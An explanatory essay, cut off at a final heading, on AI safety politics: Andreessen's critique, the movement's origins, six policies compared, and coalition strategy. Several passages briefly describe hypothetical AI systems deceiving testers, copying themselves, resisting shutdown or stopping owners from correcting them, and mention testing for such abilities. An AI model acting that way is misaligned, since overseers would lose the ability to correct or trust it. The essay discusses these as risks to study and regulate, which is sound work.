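False alarms still do harm. Psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* traces concerns about novels, radios and smartphones, and finds that research spending on each was often inefficient and ineffective. Fear of nuclear power probably kept coal stations running for years longer than necessary. The record of past panics is a good reason to ask for evidence before acting on a warning, but not to dismiss one unheard. Andreessen, to his credit, goes on to argue the merits.

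He calls the idea of AI deciding to kill people a category error. In his view, living things want to survive because they evolved to, while AI is mathematics that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But Martin's fear doesn't require the machine to be alive. A chess program plays to win without having any feelings about winning. Martin worries about a system that pursues some objective just as single-mindedly outside a game, and for which being switched off would be an obstacle.

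Andreessen's best point is his question about what would falsify the claim that AI could destroy us, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. Researchers can now partly answer it by testing models for the abilities they would need to escape control, such as deceiving their testers. The Singapore consensus document reports growing evidence of some of these abilities. But a good result on today's models can't establish what later models will do. The claim that fear of AI is just a panic is also hard to falsify, because any new warning, however well supported, can be dismissed as more panic.

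### When the worried people are the builders

Some of the people worried about advanced AI are building it, unlike the doctors who feared the bicycle. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unfamiliarity can't explain their concern. In YouGov's survey, people who had worked in the technology industry were also about as concerned as everyone else about technology ending the human race.

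Andreessen replies that when AI builders say their product might end the world, it is a way of boasting about it, and that outsiders should watch what the builders do rather than what they say. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who said of the guilt-stricken physicist Robert Oppenheimer that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. He also thinks some builders want regulation that would shut out competitors, and compares them to the bootleggers who profited from the American ban on alcohol while sincere reformers, the "Baptists", gave them cover.

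This is a fair reason to discount what a chief executive says, but a weaker reason to discount people who gain nothing from their warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Andreessen would call him a Baptist, which concedes that he is sincere but leaves open whether he is right.

The gene-splicing case shows that people who build a technology can overestimate its dangers, and that their expertise can help them correct the mistake. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. Their fears turned out to be largely exaggerated, but they understood the technology well enough to design sensible tests, and they changed their minds when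 the results came in.

### A worry that grew up among enthusiasts

Concern about advanced AI started largely among people who wanted much more technology, which would be surprising if it were distrust of technology under another name. In the 1990s the Extropians, a mostly Californian circle of transhumanists, used an early email list to discuss how technology might end ageing, expand the mind and take people into space. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build it. Within a few years he had concluded that a superintelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and the institute turned to making one safe. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works.

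Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* set out the principle of **differential technological development**, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a method for making new pathogens will arrive in 2040 and a vaccine system that can defeat them in 2045, leaving the world exposed for five years. If governments delayed the pathogen method by three years and funded the vaccine system well enough to bring it forward by two, both would arrive in 2043, and nobody would have to give up either.

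The same paper counts a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential risk, because humanity would never reach its potential. By that standard, Kirkpatrick Sale's small self-sufficient communities would be a catastrophe. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom argued that total risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, since it could then help them deal with other dangerous technologies. Many people who worry about AI today would disagree with him about the timing, but his argument is plainly different from Joan's.

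Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, was no more a technophobe than Bostrom, but he wanted some technologies never to arrive, while Bostrom mainly wanted to change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (*Wired*, 2000), Joy argued that people should give up the most dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His list of targets was longer than Bostrom's, and would have included some of the genetic research that Martin hopes will cure inherited diseases. He also admitted, with obvious discomfort, that he saw some merit in a passage by Ted Kaczynski about people becoming dependent on machines.

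The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that those racing to build superhuman AI and those warning about it share the same transhumanist roots. Both critics are hostile to both groups. Neither origins nor psychology can settle who is right, but these shared origins count against the theory that AI safety is old-fashioned technophobia.

### Answering the charge of Luddism

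The charge persists anyway. The manifesto credits technology and markets with centuries of progress "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites".

Advocates of AI safety usually answer this charge by listing technologies they favour, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Such a list is better evidence than a plain denial when it includes unpopular things, such as medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, because advocates have little to gain from praising them. Others compare themselves to engineers who want bridges to be safe but don't oppose building them. This comparison helps less than it seems to, because engineers know how to build a safe bridge, while many of the most worried people think nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence.

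A third answer develops Bostrom's principle. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", short for defensive or differential acceleration. He would speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software, and avoid concentrating control of AI in a few hands. This makes it easier to distinguish sincere supporters of technology from disguised opponents, because sincere supporters should be able to name technologies they want to speed up.

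Crawford approaches the question as a supporter of progress. In exchanges with readers on Roots of Progress, he denies being a "safetyist" and calls the choice between safetyism and its opposite a false one. He thinks nuclear power went wrong because its system of review and approval gave regulators no incentive to weigh costs against benefits. For AI, he wants effective safety engineering without that kind of regulatory agency, and he opposes stopping or pausing development.

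Crawford and Martin agree about a great deal, but they differ over whether people can learn from the first serious failure. At Three Mile Island the reactor core partly melted, the containment held, and the industry improved its training and procedures. Safety engineering can work without prior approval if people can survive mistakes and notice them. Martin accepts that for chatbots, but not for a system that might stop its owners from correcting it, because there might be no second attempt.

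Some of Crawford's readers suspect that even moderate safety advocates are asking for more than they admit. One writes that if developers must stop until they have guaranteed alignment, meaning that AI reliably does what people want, "we will never proceed". Another says nobody can know the real risks in advance. A sceptic could add that AI may soon produce much of the progress in every other field, so someone who welcomes new medicines but blocks advanced AI could end up blocking the medicines too.

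The objection is right about Stop AI, whose ban would be permanent. How far it applies to the others depends on the conditions they set. The biologists of the 1970s set conditions that laboratories could meet, and their pause on most of the work ended within a year. A pause "until it is proven safe" might never end unless somebody says what would count as proof and who would judge it. PauseAI's halt would be more credible as a pause if the group could point to a test that a future system might pass.

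A long delay also has drawbacks. Andreessen says that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths that an AI could have prevented a form of murder. Suppose that advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year and that a pause would delay it by ten years, so that 50 million people died who would otherwise have been saved. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than that in expectation if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Martin thinks the cut would be far bigger, and Andreessen thinks there is almost no risk to cut, so they could love technology equally and still disagree about a pause.

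## Which policies both groups would support

Unlike Andreessen and Martin, Joan and Martin disagree about technology but both want AI slowed down. How much that helps a campaigner depends on which laws they would both vote for.

Six proposals show the range of possible outcomes: a local moratorium on data centres, compulsory independent testing of the most capable models, legal liability for developers, an international slowdown that inspectors could verify, public money for AI safety research, and wider use of narrow AI (systems built for one task) in medicine. Joan and Martin support a law for **compatible reasons** if a single version of it could give each of them what they want. Pollsters usually publish results for the whole public, not separately for people who distrust technology, so the views given here for Joan and Martin are mostly inference.

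### Wanting politicians to act

A large survey experiment shows that knowing people want political action on AI reveals little about which laws they want. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. The research institute RFBerlin published it as a discussion paper, without peer review. The researchers randomly assigned people to read either no speech or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. They then asked, "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" Of the 3,304 people who read no speech, 64% said yes.

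Respondents could then choose as many of nine policies as they liked. Three would restrain technology or the companies behind it: a tax on firms that use robots, breaking up the biggest technology companies, and stronger rules on AI and social media. Five would compensate or prepare workers: a minimum wage, a universal income, lower taxes on wages, better unemployment benefits, and training. The ninth would promote technology through tax credits for innovation. None of the nine addresses Martin's fear. Even the "stronger regulations" option is about privacy, data collection and face recognition.

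The pessimistic speech raised the share of people who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but it raised support for regulation, redistribution and education only slightly, about as much as the other two speeches did, including the optimistic one. A campaigner who frightens people about AI may therefore gain supporters for intervention in general without gaining many for a specific bill.

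People also wrote down their reasons, which a language model sorted into categories. One category, "security", covered privacy, surveillance and threats to human existence, so the results can't show how many respondents share Martin's fear.

Respondents could also offer to sign one of three real petitions on the website Change.org. Among people who had read no speech, 17% chose a petition to protect workers from technological change, 16% a balanced one and 12% one to promote new technology, while the rest chose none. No petition asked politicians to stop or slow AI, so the 17% is a poor measure of opposition to technology. Only about 3% of all respondents signed on the website, but the survey gave them the link only at the end, when some were probably tired of answering questions.

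Among the 2,194 respondents who, like Joan, had negative feelings towards technology, the balanced speech, which promised to promote AI and protect workers, cut willingness to sign any petition by 6.6 points. The pessimistic speech raised their support for the worker-protection petition by 4.5 points, compared with 0.9 points in the whole sample. These results fit the idea that a message like Martin's, which welcomes technology but wants safeguards, puts off people who dislike technology.

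However, the evidence is weak. The balanced speech also cut signing by 3.5 points in the whole sample, and the gap between 3.5 and 6.6 could be due to chance. The researchers asked about feelings towards technology after people had read the speeches, so the speeches may have changed who counted as disliking technology. Two months later, a smaller follow-up survey found no lasting effect of any speech on policy preferences.

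### New York's pause on data centres

Local moratoriums have the most recent polling of these measures. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first American state to pause large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Fifty megawatts is enough electricity for about 45,000 homes. Officials will use the year to study energy demand, water and air quality, and write common standards.

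The pause covers only permit applications that are still incomplete, according to *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. It makes exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education, as King (2026) reports in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*. In Orangetown, north of New York City, a developer's lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that the order allowed a 15-megawatt expansion because the whole site would stay below 50 megawatts. The town's planning board still demanded a deeper environmental review.

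The legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June. It would pause permits for data centres above 20 megawatts, set separate electricity and water rates for data centres, and make them produce their own power, some of it renewable. In early December the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

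Voters supported Hochul's pause by two to one in an August poll by Siena University, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Pollsters may be describing a limited measure, though. In June, before the order, Siena asked about "a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers", which someone who likes data centres could support. In October, only 2% of likely voters told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI data centres mattered most in their choice of governor, compared with 22% who named the economy.

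Joan would support the pause because, like the governor, she worries about higher electricity bills and the depletion of natural resources. She would also like to see fewer computers. Martin has less to gain, because the order sets its limit by electricity use, whether a data centre trains the world's most capable model or stores holiday photographs. He would care more about the new state office in the same announcement, which will begin by regulating advanced AI and will give developers a way to report critical safety incidents.

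The governor doesn't distrust technology in general. She calls her administration "pro-technology, pro-innovation", and she started Empire AI, a public research project with a supercomputer in Buffalo, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the legislature's bill. These companies may expect the order to do little harm to their plans, or they may only want to avoid something worse.

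### Whether local bans slow frontier training

Frontier training, which produces the most capable new models, is probably the easiest AI work to move. Because no customer is waiting for an answer, the computers can be wherever a company finds land, electricity and a willing local government. In June, the town of East Fishkill, New York, adopted a three-year moratorium that headed off a possible one-gigawatt data centre, twenty times the state's threshold, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026). The town's moratorium does not stop the developer from building somewhere else.

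Large numbers of blocked applications can also exaggerate the effect. In May 2026, New York's grid operator had requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*. But developers can request connections in several places and build in only one, so blocking a request may not reduce how much the industry builds.

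The argument that local bans on data centres help AI safety depends on computing power being scarce. Training more capable models usually takes more computing power, so anything that makes data centres slower or more expensive to build could delay those models and give safety researchers more time. Local opponents may cause this delay even if they don't care about AI safety.

The size of the delay depends on how much building can move. Suppose that American AI developers would have 100 units of computing power at the end of next year, and that the total doubles every year. (All the numbers are invented.) Places with moratoriums would have hosted 10 of the units, and developers build 8 of those elsewhere in time. The industry has 98 units and reaches 100 about 11 days late. If the moratoriums spread to places that would have hosted 40 units, and developers can move only half of them, the industry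 has 80 units and reaches 100 almost four months late. (The delay in years is the base-2 logarithm of 100 divided by the number of units left.)

Even a real shortage may not reduce frontier training. A company that uses 70 units to serve customers and 30 for research and training could absorb a loss of 20 entirely by serving fewer customers or charging them more. Joan might then notice fewer chatbots, while the model Martin fears arrives on time. The company would also lose income that pays for later training, so training could still be delayed, but by less.

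A moratorium could even make Martin's situation worse. Developers might move to a country with no testing law, where American regulators can't inspect anything. Companies might also stockpile chips during a pause and install them all at once when it ends. But a state that controls permits can attach conditions to them, and New York could in principle require companies to test models trained in its data centres. The conditions it has discussed so far concern power, water and payments to the local community.

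A few one-year pauses will therefore probably delay frontier training very little. The effect would grow if many states acted together, and at least 15 others were considering a ban or moratorium in October. But Project Jupiter in New Mexico, one of the most important sites, may escape even a strict state pause. It is a 1,400-acre campus that will provide AI infrastructure for Oracle and OpenAI, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The state's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause *new* large projects on her first day in office, which presumably exempts Project Jupiter.

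### Compulsory testing

Martin wants independent experts to test the most capable models before release, and ideally before a company uses them internally. Testers could check whether a model can deceive an overseer, copy itself to another computer or help someone make a biological weapon. A bad result would give the government a reason to block the model.

Joan would rather have a tested model than an untested one, but she might dislike what happens if it passes. A safety certificate also lets a company sell the model, and she expects a machine to appear in her doctor's waiting room next. She mildly supports a law requiring tests, and hopes models will fail them.

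The closest poll is Quinnipiac's from September 2026, in which 30% wanted to stop development until someone could evaluate safety. The question didn't specify a law or who would do the testing. The choice of tester matters to the public, and Dreksler and colleagues found that people often trust governments to manage AI little more than they trust technology companies. This is a reason to use independent testers, if people believe they are independent.

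### Liability for developers

Liability law makes a company pay for harm its product causes. Joan could support it because of ordinary harms such as false accusations. In 2024, Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York legislators, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Someone falsely accused in this way might reasonably want to sue. Joan may also hope that the risk of lawsuits will discourage companies from releasing so many gadgets.

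Martin wants liability to make developers careful about catastrophes, but ordinary liability does this badly, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and nobody can sue if everybody dies. If a company worth $100 billion trains a model with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million a year, a twentieth of that.

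Advocates have suggested ways around this. Lawmakers could require insurance, although no insurer could cover $2 trillion. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that came close to being much worse. Joan would not object, because companies would pay more when they harm people.

Liability is perhaps the policy that best suits both Joan and Martin, because neither has to give up anything for the other. The danger is a compromise law that covers invented accusations and faulty driverless cars but exempts frontier developers that have passed a test. Such a law would address most of Joan's complaint but not Martin's.

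### An international slowdown

A verified international slowdown is an agreement between governments to limit the training of the most capable systems and to let inspectors check compliance. Martin may want this more than any of the others, because a slowdown in one country could give another country the lead. Inspectors could count chips and monitor large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

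Joan likes the word "slowdown" but has no particular interest in inspectors, and an agreement on frontier training wouldn't take existing AI out of her shops. Some national conservatives share her unease but might still object to foreign inspectors in American data centres.

In Politico's September 2026 survey, 48% favoured pausing development, but that figure is only a rough guide to support for a treaty, which would bind rival countries too. Some of the people who told CBS News that the United States needs to develop AI to compete might accept a slowdown if rivals had to slow down as well. Dreksler and colleagues report general public support for international governance of AI, but people who support governance in general may not support foreign inspectors.

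### Research money and medical AI

The remaining two proposals divide Joan and Martin. Martin wants public money for AI safety research because companies have too little incentive to publish bad news about their products. Joan may see the same money as a subsidy that helps companies sell AI. Some of Martin's allies would partly agree with her, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and could speed up the race that worries them.

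The disagreement could arise over New York's exemption for research centres. Martin would welcome it because safety researchers need computers, but Joan would question it because a building is just as noisy when a university owns it.

Martin and Joan disagree most clearly about medicine. A program that only looks for tumours in scans can't plan, persuade anybody or resist its owners, so Martin sees great benefit and almost none of the danger he fears. Joan sees another machine between herself and a doctor. One possible compromise is to have both an AI tool and a human read medical scans, as 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted. Joan might accept that because she is grateful for her cataract operation, but she would see it as a safeguard against AI, while Martin would see it as a way to get more AI into hospitals.

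### The six proposals compared

What Joan and Martin want is inference throughout the table. The last column marks what pollsters have asked the public as a whole.

| Proposal | Joan, who distrusts technology | Martin, an AI safety advocate | Compatible reasons? | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data-centre moratorium | Supports it, for lower bills and fewer machines | Mild support, if it makes computing power scarcer | Yes, during the pause | Polled: two to one for New York's pause (Siena, August 2026) |
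| Independent testing of the most capable models | Mild support, and hopes they fail | Strong support | Yes, until a model passes | Partly polled: 30% would stop development until somebody can evaluate safety (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |
| Liability for developers | Supports it, for everyday harms | Supports it, if it covers catastrophes | Yes, if the law covers both | Inferred |
| Verified international slowdown | Likes the slower pace, indifferent to inspectors | Strong support | Partly | Partly polled: 48% for pausing development (Politico, September 2026) |
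| Public money for safety research | Indifferent or opposed | Supports it | No | Inferred |
| Narrow AI in medicine | Wary, and wants a doctor involved | Supports it | No, though both may accept a tool plus a doctor | Partly polled: 81% want a tool and a human to read scans (Quinnipiac, March 2026) |

The two groups agree most on measures that restrict companies and least on measures that help AI do something useful. A campaigner who looked only at the first four rows would overestimate how much the groups have in common.

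### When the conditions are met

Joan and Martin can support the same restriction for years and then disagree once it has served its purpose. If Martin trusts the tests for a model and it passes them, he has no further objection to it. Joan may still object, because she minds what the model does to shops, friendships and habits, and the tests only measure whether it could cause a disaster.

A pollster could find the split among supporters of testing by asking one more question: "If independent testers found the system safe, should the company be free to release it?" Suppose, in a made-up example, that 70 people in 100 support compulsory testing, and that 45 of those would allow the release while 25 would not. A campaign for testing could count on all 70, but a campaign to block a model that had passed could count on only 25.

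Those 25 would not all be like Joan. Members of Stop AI demand a permanent ban, so their opposition is as unconditional as any general opponent's. Some conditions are also very hard to meet. For example, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Joan could help withhold that support indefinitely.

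The data-centre debate is already approaching the same point. In New Mexico, lawmakers are discussing an 18-month moratorium and rules that would make data centres pay for their own energy, while a handful of Democrats want an outright ban. Supporters of all these proposals can vote for a pause, but only some will accept what follows it. Micaela Lara Cadena, a legislator who proposed a moratorium in July, told KRWG that politicians who helped bring Project Jupiter to the state now support a pause to weaken the rules that come after it.

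In New York, 63% of voters told Siena in September that they wouldn't want a data centre near their part of the state after the moratorium expires. Many of them would presumably accept one elsewhere, so the poll doesn't measure general distrust. Hochul's administration hopes to change some minds by suggesting that developers pay local communities $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million for a 50-megawatt site. Regulators must publish a proposal for connecting very large electricity users to the grid by 12 February 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The permit pause can last only until July. After that, residents who objected to higher bills may be satisfied if the developer pays for its own power, but Joan will probably still object.

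## Whether AI safety advocates should ally with people who distrust technology

Joan's neighbours are forming a group to stop a data centre, and they ask Martin to speak at the first meeting. He could vote the same way as Joan without ever meeting her, but if he speaks, his name goes on the leaflet next to hers, and people will judge each of them by what the other says.

AI safety organisations face the same choice on a larger scale. They can back the same bill as another group without talking to it, form a coalition for one bill and dissolve it afterwards, or build a lasting movement that recruits anybody unhappy about AI. Most of the disagreement is about the last option.

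### The case against a mass movement

Leicht thinks a popular movement would keep demanding the wrong things, because useful AI safety policy changes as quickly as the technology does. A few years ago campaigners might have demanded a halt to AI development at GPT-4's level of ability, or special rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. He thinks either demand would be basically unworkable today. A handful of experts can drop an outdated demand in a week, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed when it is dropped.

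Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and keep to the same goal, because everyone can count road deaths. There is no similar count for a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects a movement's members to judge success by things they can see, which leaves room for people with other aims to take the movement over.

He also thinks a movement would damage the influence advocates already have. The revolt against the federal moratorium on state AI laws worked, he argues, because senators believed it was spontaneous. If groups with AI safety donors had organised it, the moratorium's defenders could have dismissed every phone call as "astroturf", fake grass-roots support. Experts would also lose credibility, since few outsiders can tell a researcher who advises a committee from a protester who chains himself to a door.

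Leicht prefers separate organisations that each speak for one group or issue, such as artists worried about copyright. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by backing laws against sexual images of children. Such a group is harder to take over, and its mistakes don't discredit everyone who works on AI safety.

In another essay, Leicht recommends a deal with the "tech right", the technology investors and officials around President Trump. He fears that the populists who might replace them would slow useful AI at home and abroad and push the most powerful systems further into secrecy. He also warns that a senator who sponsors a safety bill with little chance of passing may behave differently once in power.

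One of his observations seems to support the opposite conclusion. He asks why David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attacked AI safety advocates more than people who were clearly more hostile to technology. Part of his answer is that the Republican Party has powerful members who worry about jobs and children, but no "AI safety senators", so Sacks could attack safety advocates without political consequences. This gives safety advocates a reason to seek allies who have voters behind them.

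### The case for a broad coalition

Transformer's April 2026 essay blames the AI safety field's weakness on its insularity. Researchers and officials talked among themselves for years, and industry lobbyists, populist politicians and angry individuals filled the space they left. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI investors and executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Advocates can't match that, so the essay looks to voters, workers and customers for power.

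The essay cites a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. It concludes that the issue may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all. Leicht could use the same poll to argue that a coalition would drop the issue at the first opportunity. The poll can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on who writes the coalition's demands.

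John Sherman, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, objected on democratic grounds in a comment on Leicht's essay, saying that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who discusses a danger to his children. Leicht replied that he welcomes anyone who takes part and objects only to insiders building a movement. He added that nobody needs to build one if the public cares as much as Sherman thinks.

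That last point is weak. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains that large groups with a shared interest often do nothing about it because each member can leave the work to others. Trade unions needed organisers even where most workers wanted better pay. Concern about AI could likewise be widespread and sincere without being organised.

Another reader doubted that changing demands would hurt, because the Brexit coalition reassembled within a decade under the same leader, now complaining that elites had thwarted it. But the reader conceded that movements whose goals keep expanding rarely produce good policy.

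### Being against AI and being for AI safety

PauseAI recruits the public, but its demand concerns only the most powerful systems. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that public pressure complements quiet work with officials and companies. PauseAI also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside groups as varied as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

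Other people in the field object that opposing AI is different from supporting AI safety. Someone who wants AI out of schools may not care how a laboratory tests its models. A nationalist may like the idea of stopping AI but reject the treaty needed to stop it everywhere. The usual reply is that allies need to agree only on the issue they are working on together.

How convincing that is depends on what an advocate wants. If Martin wanted only to stop advanced AI, Joan's reasons would hardly matter to him. But he also wants safety research, medical AI and international inspectors, which she opposes or doesn't care about.

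Each side may also think the other's main claim is false. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that some opponents of AI dismiss extinction warnings as industry hype, while some safety advocates think campaigners greatly exaggerate data centres' water use. If the two groups wrote a joint leaflet, they would have to leave out one or both claims, or some of them would be endorsing something they don't believe.

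### How demands drift

Humans First has already tested some of these predictions. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January 2026, and the centre gave it a start-up loan. It was meant to be nonpartisan, with a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. In March, dozens of New Yorkers, including an associate of Steve Bannon and an organiser who had made his name in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement, met in a church hall. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the nonpartisan approach ended exactly a month later, when the group rebranded as "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an "America First AI policy".

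The Transformer essay appeared at about the same time. One of the main advocates of broad alliances in it was Alex McCoy, the head of Humans First's left coalition.

By October the group's platform included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls could suit Martin if they keep advanced chips away from careless developers. Visa restrictions have no obvious benefit for him and might keep out safety researchers.

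The group changed within months, much as Leicht feared, but it did not abandon safety. In May its leader, Amy Kremer, joined Bannon and more than 60 Trump allies in a letter urging the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release (Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026)). That is close to the policy Martin wants most, and a San Francisco research centre could hardly have mobilised these people under its own name.

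Ordinary recruitment can shift a group's purpose even if nobody plans a takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has 100 members, 60 of whom joined because they fear losing control of advanced AI. If only one in five new recruits shares that fear, members who hold it lose their majority after about 33 people join. If the group decides by vote, its purpose could change after one good month of recruiting.

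Allies may also leave. The sociologists Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed 5,398 demonstrators at American antiwar protests between 2007 and 2009. Many Democrats had marched largely because they opposed a Republican president. Although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued, they stopped coming once their party won elections. A campaign against AI that depends on dislike of particular billionaires or a particular president could shrink just as quickly.

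### Guilt by association and partisan sorting

The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories down. One employee's podcast remarks were enough to give the centre the problem Leicht describes.

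Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) accused Humans First of astroturfing, citing its incorporation records, its loan and the Green Party members who had organised some of its protests. Townhall was defending Trump's plans for data centres, so it might have attacked the group on other grounds if its history had been different. But the group's link to the Center for AI Safety was real, which made the accusation easier to make.

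Partisan sorting happens when people take a position because their party holds it, until the issue divides voters along party lines, as taxes and guns do. In experiments on climate policy, the psychologists Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman (2018) found that both Democrats and Republicans supported a policy more when they thought their own party had proposed it. An AI testing law could similarly lose the support of one party's voters if they came to see it as the other party's policy, even if its content stayed the same.

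Opinion on AI has not yet fully divided along party lines. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes alliances across the parties and splits inside them. Opinion on data centres has divided further by party. In Wisconsin, a gap opened between the parties in less than a year.

A group that speaks only to conservatives could slow partisan sorting by giving Republicans a Republican source for the argument. In a field experiment by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021), a month of online ads featuring conservative speakers raised Republicans' understanding of climate change by several percentage points in two congressional districts. So rebranding Humans First may have been a good tactic, provided that someone else talks to the left.

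### Radical wings

A movement's radical wing can help its moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole cause look dangerous. Sociologists call both outcomes radical flank effects.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants read about a moderate group and, in some versions, a radical one. The moderate group gained support when the radicals used extreme tactics, because it looked less radical by comparison. Radical demands alone had no such effect. If that carries over to AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban won't by itself make PauseAI look moderate.

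A study outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway for a week. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is a correlation, though, and people who were already becoming more sympathetic to the cause may also have followed the news more closely.

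But radical groups usually lose support when they use extreme tactics. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in several experiments that extreme protest, such as blocking roads or damaging property, reduced support for the movement that used it.

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates whom the public sees as clearly separate, but he doubts that AI safety groups would look separate, since they share funders and staff. The experiments can't settle this, because they presented participants with two distinct organisations. The online posts that blamed all "AI doomers" for the attack on Altman's home can't settle it either, because they don't show what the wider public concluded. A pollster could have found out by asking people about a specific moderate organisation before and after the attack.

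### The comparison with nuclear power

People who warn against alliances often point to environmentalists, who helped turn the public against nuclear power and so, the argument goes, kept the world burning coal. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, fits this argument well. In the 1960s its board accepted a nuclear power station at Diablo Canyon in California, partly to protect a stretch of sand dunes from development. In 1974 it came out against new reactors until the country met certain conditions. Some concerned safety and waste, but one called for policies to curb excessive energy use and unnecessary economic growth, which no improvement in reactor design could satisfy. The club still opposes nuclear power.

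Opposing nuclear power can be costly. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's closure of reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths caused by air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced them.

The comparison is weaker as an explanation of why nuclear power stalled. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand probably contributed more to the decline than protesters did.

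The comparison also fits advanced AI only in part. Environmentalists wanted clean air and opposed a technology that would have made the air cleaner. Martin doesn't think a superintelligent system would give him what he wants, so opposing one is not self-defeating in that way. The comparison applies much better to medical AI, or to software that finds security holes before attackers do. It could also apply to frontier models, if a ban on careful companies put careless ones in the lead.

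The campaign against nuclear testing is a closer parallel. In the early 1960s many parents worried about strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests that was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. Their concern helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The fallout diminished, public interest faded, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty gave the parents what they wanted, but it was only a modest first step for people who feared nuclear war, and they lost much of their audience. A law that only kept AI out of consumer products could likewise satisfy people who distrust technology and leave AI safety advocates with less public support.

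### What message tests can show

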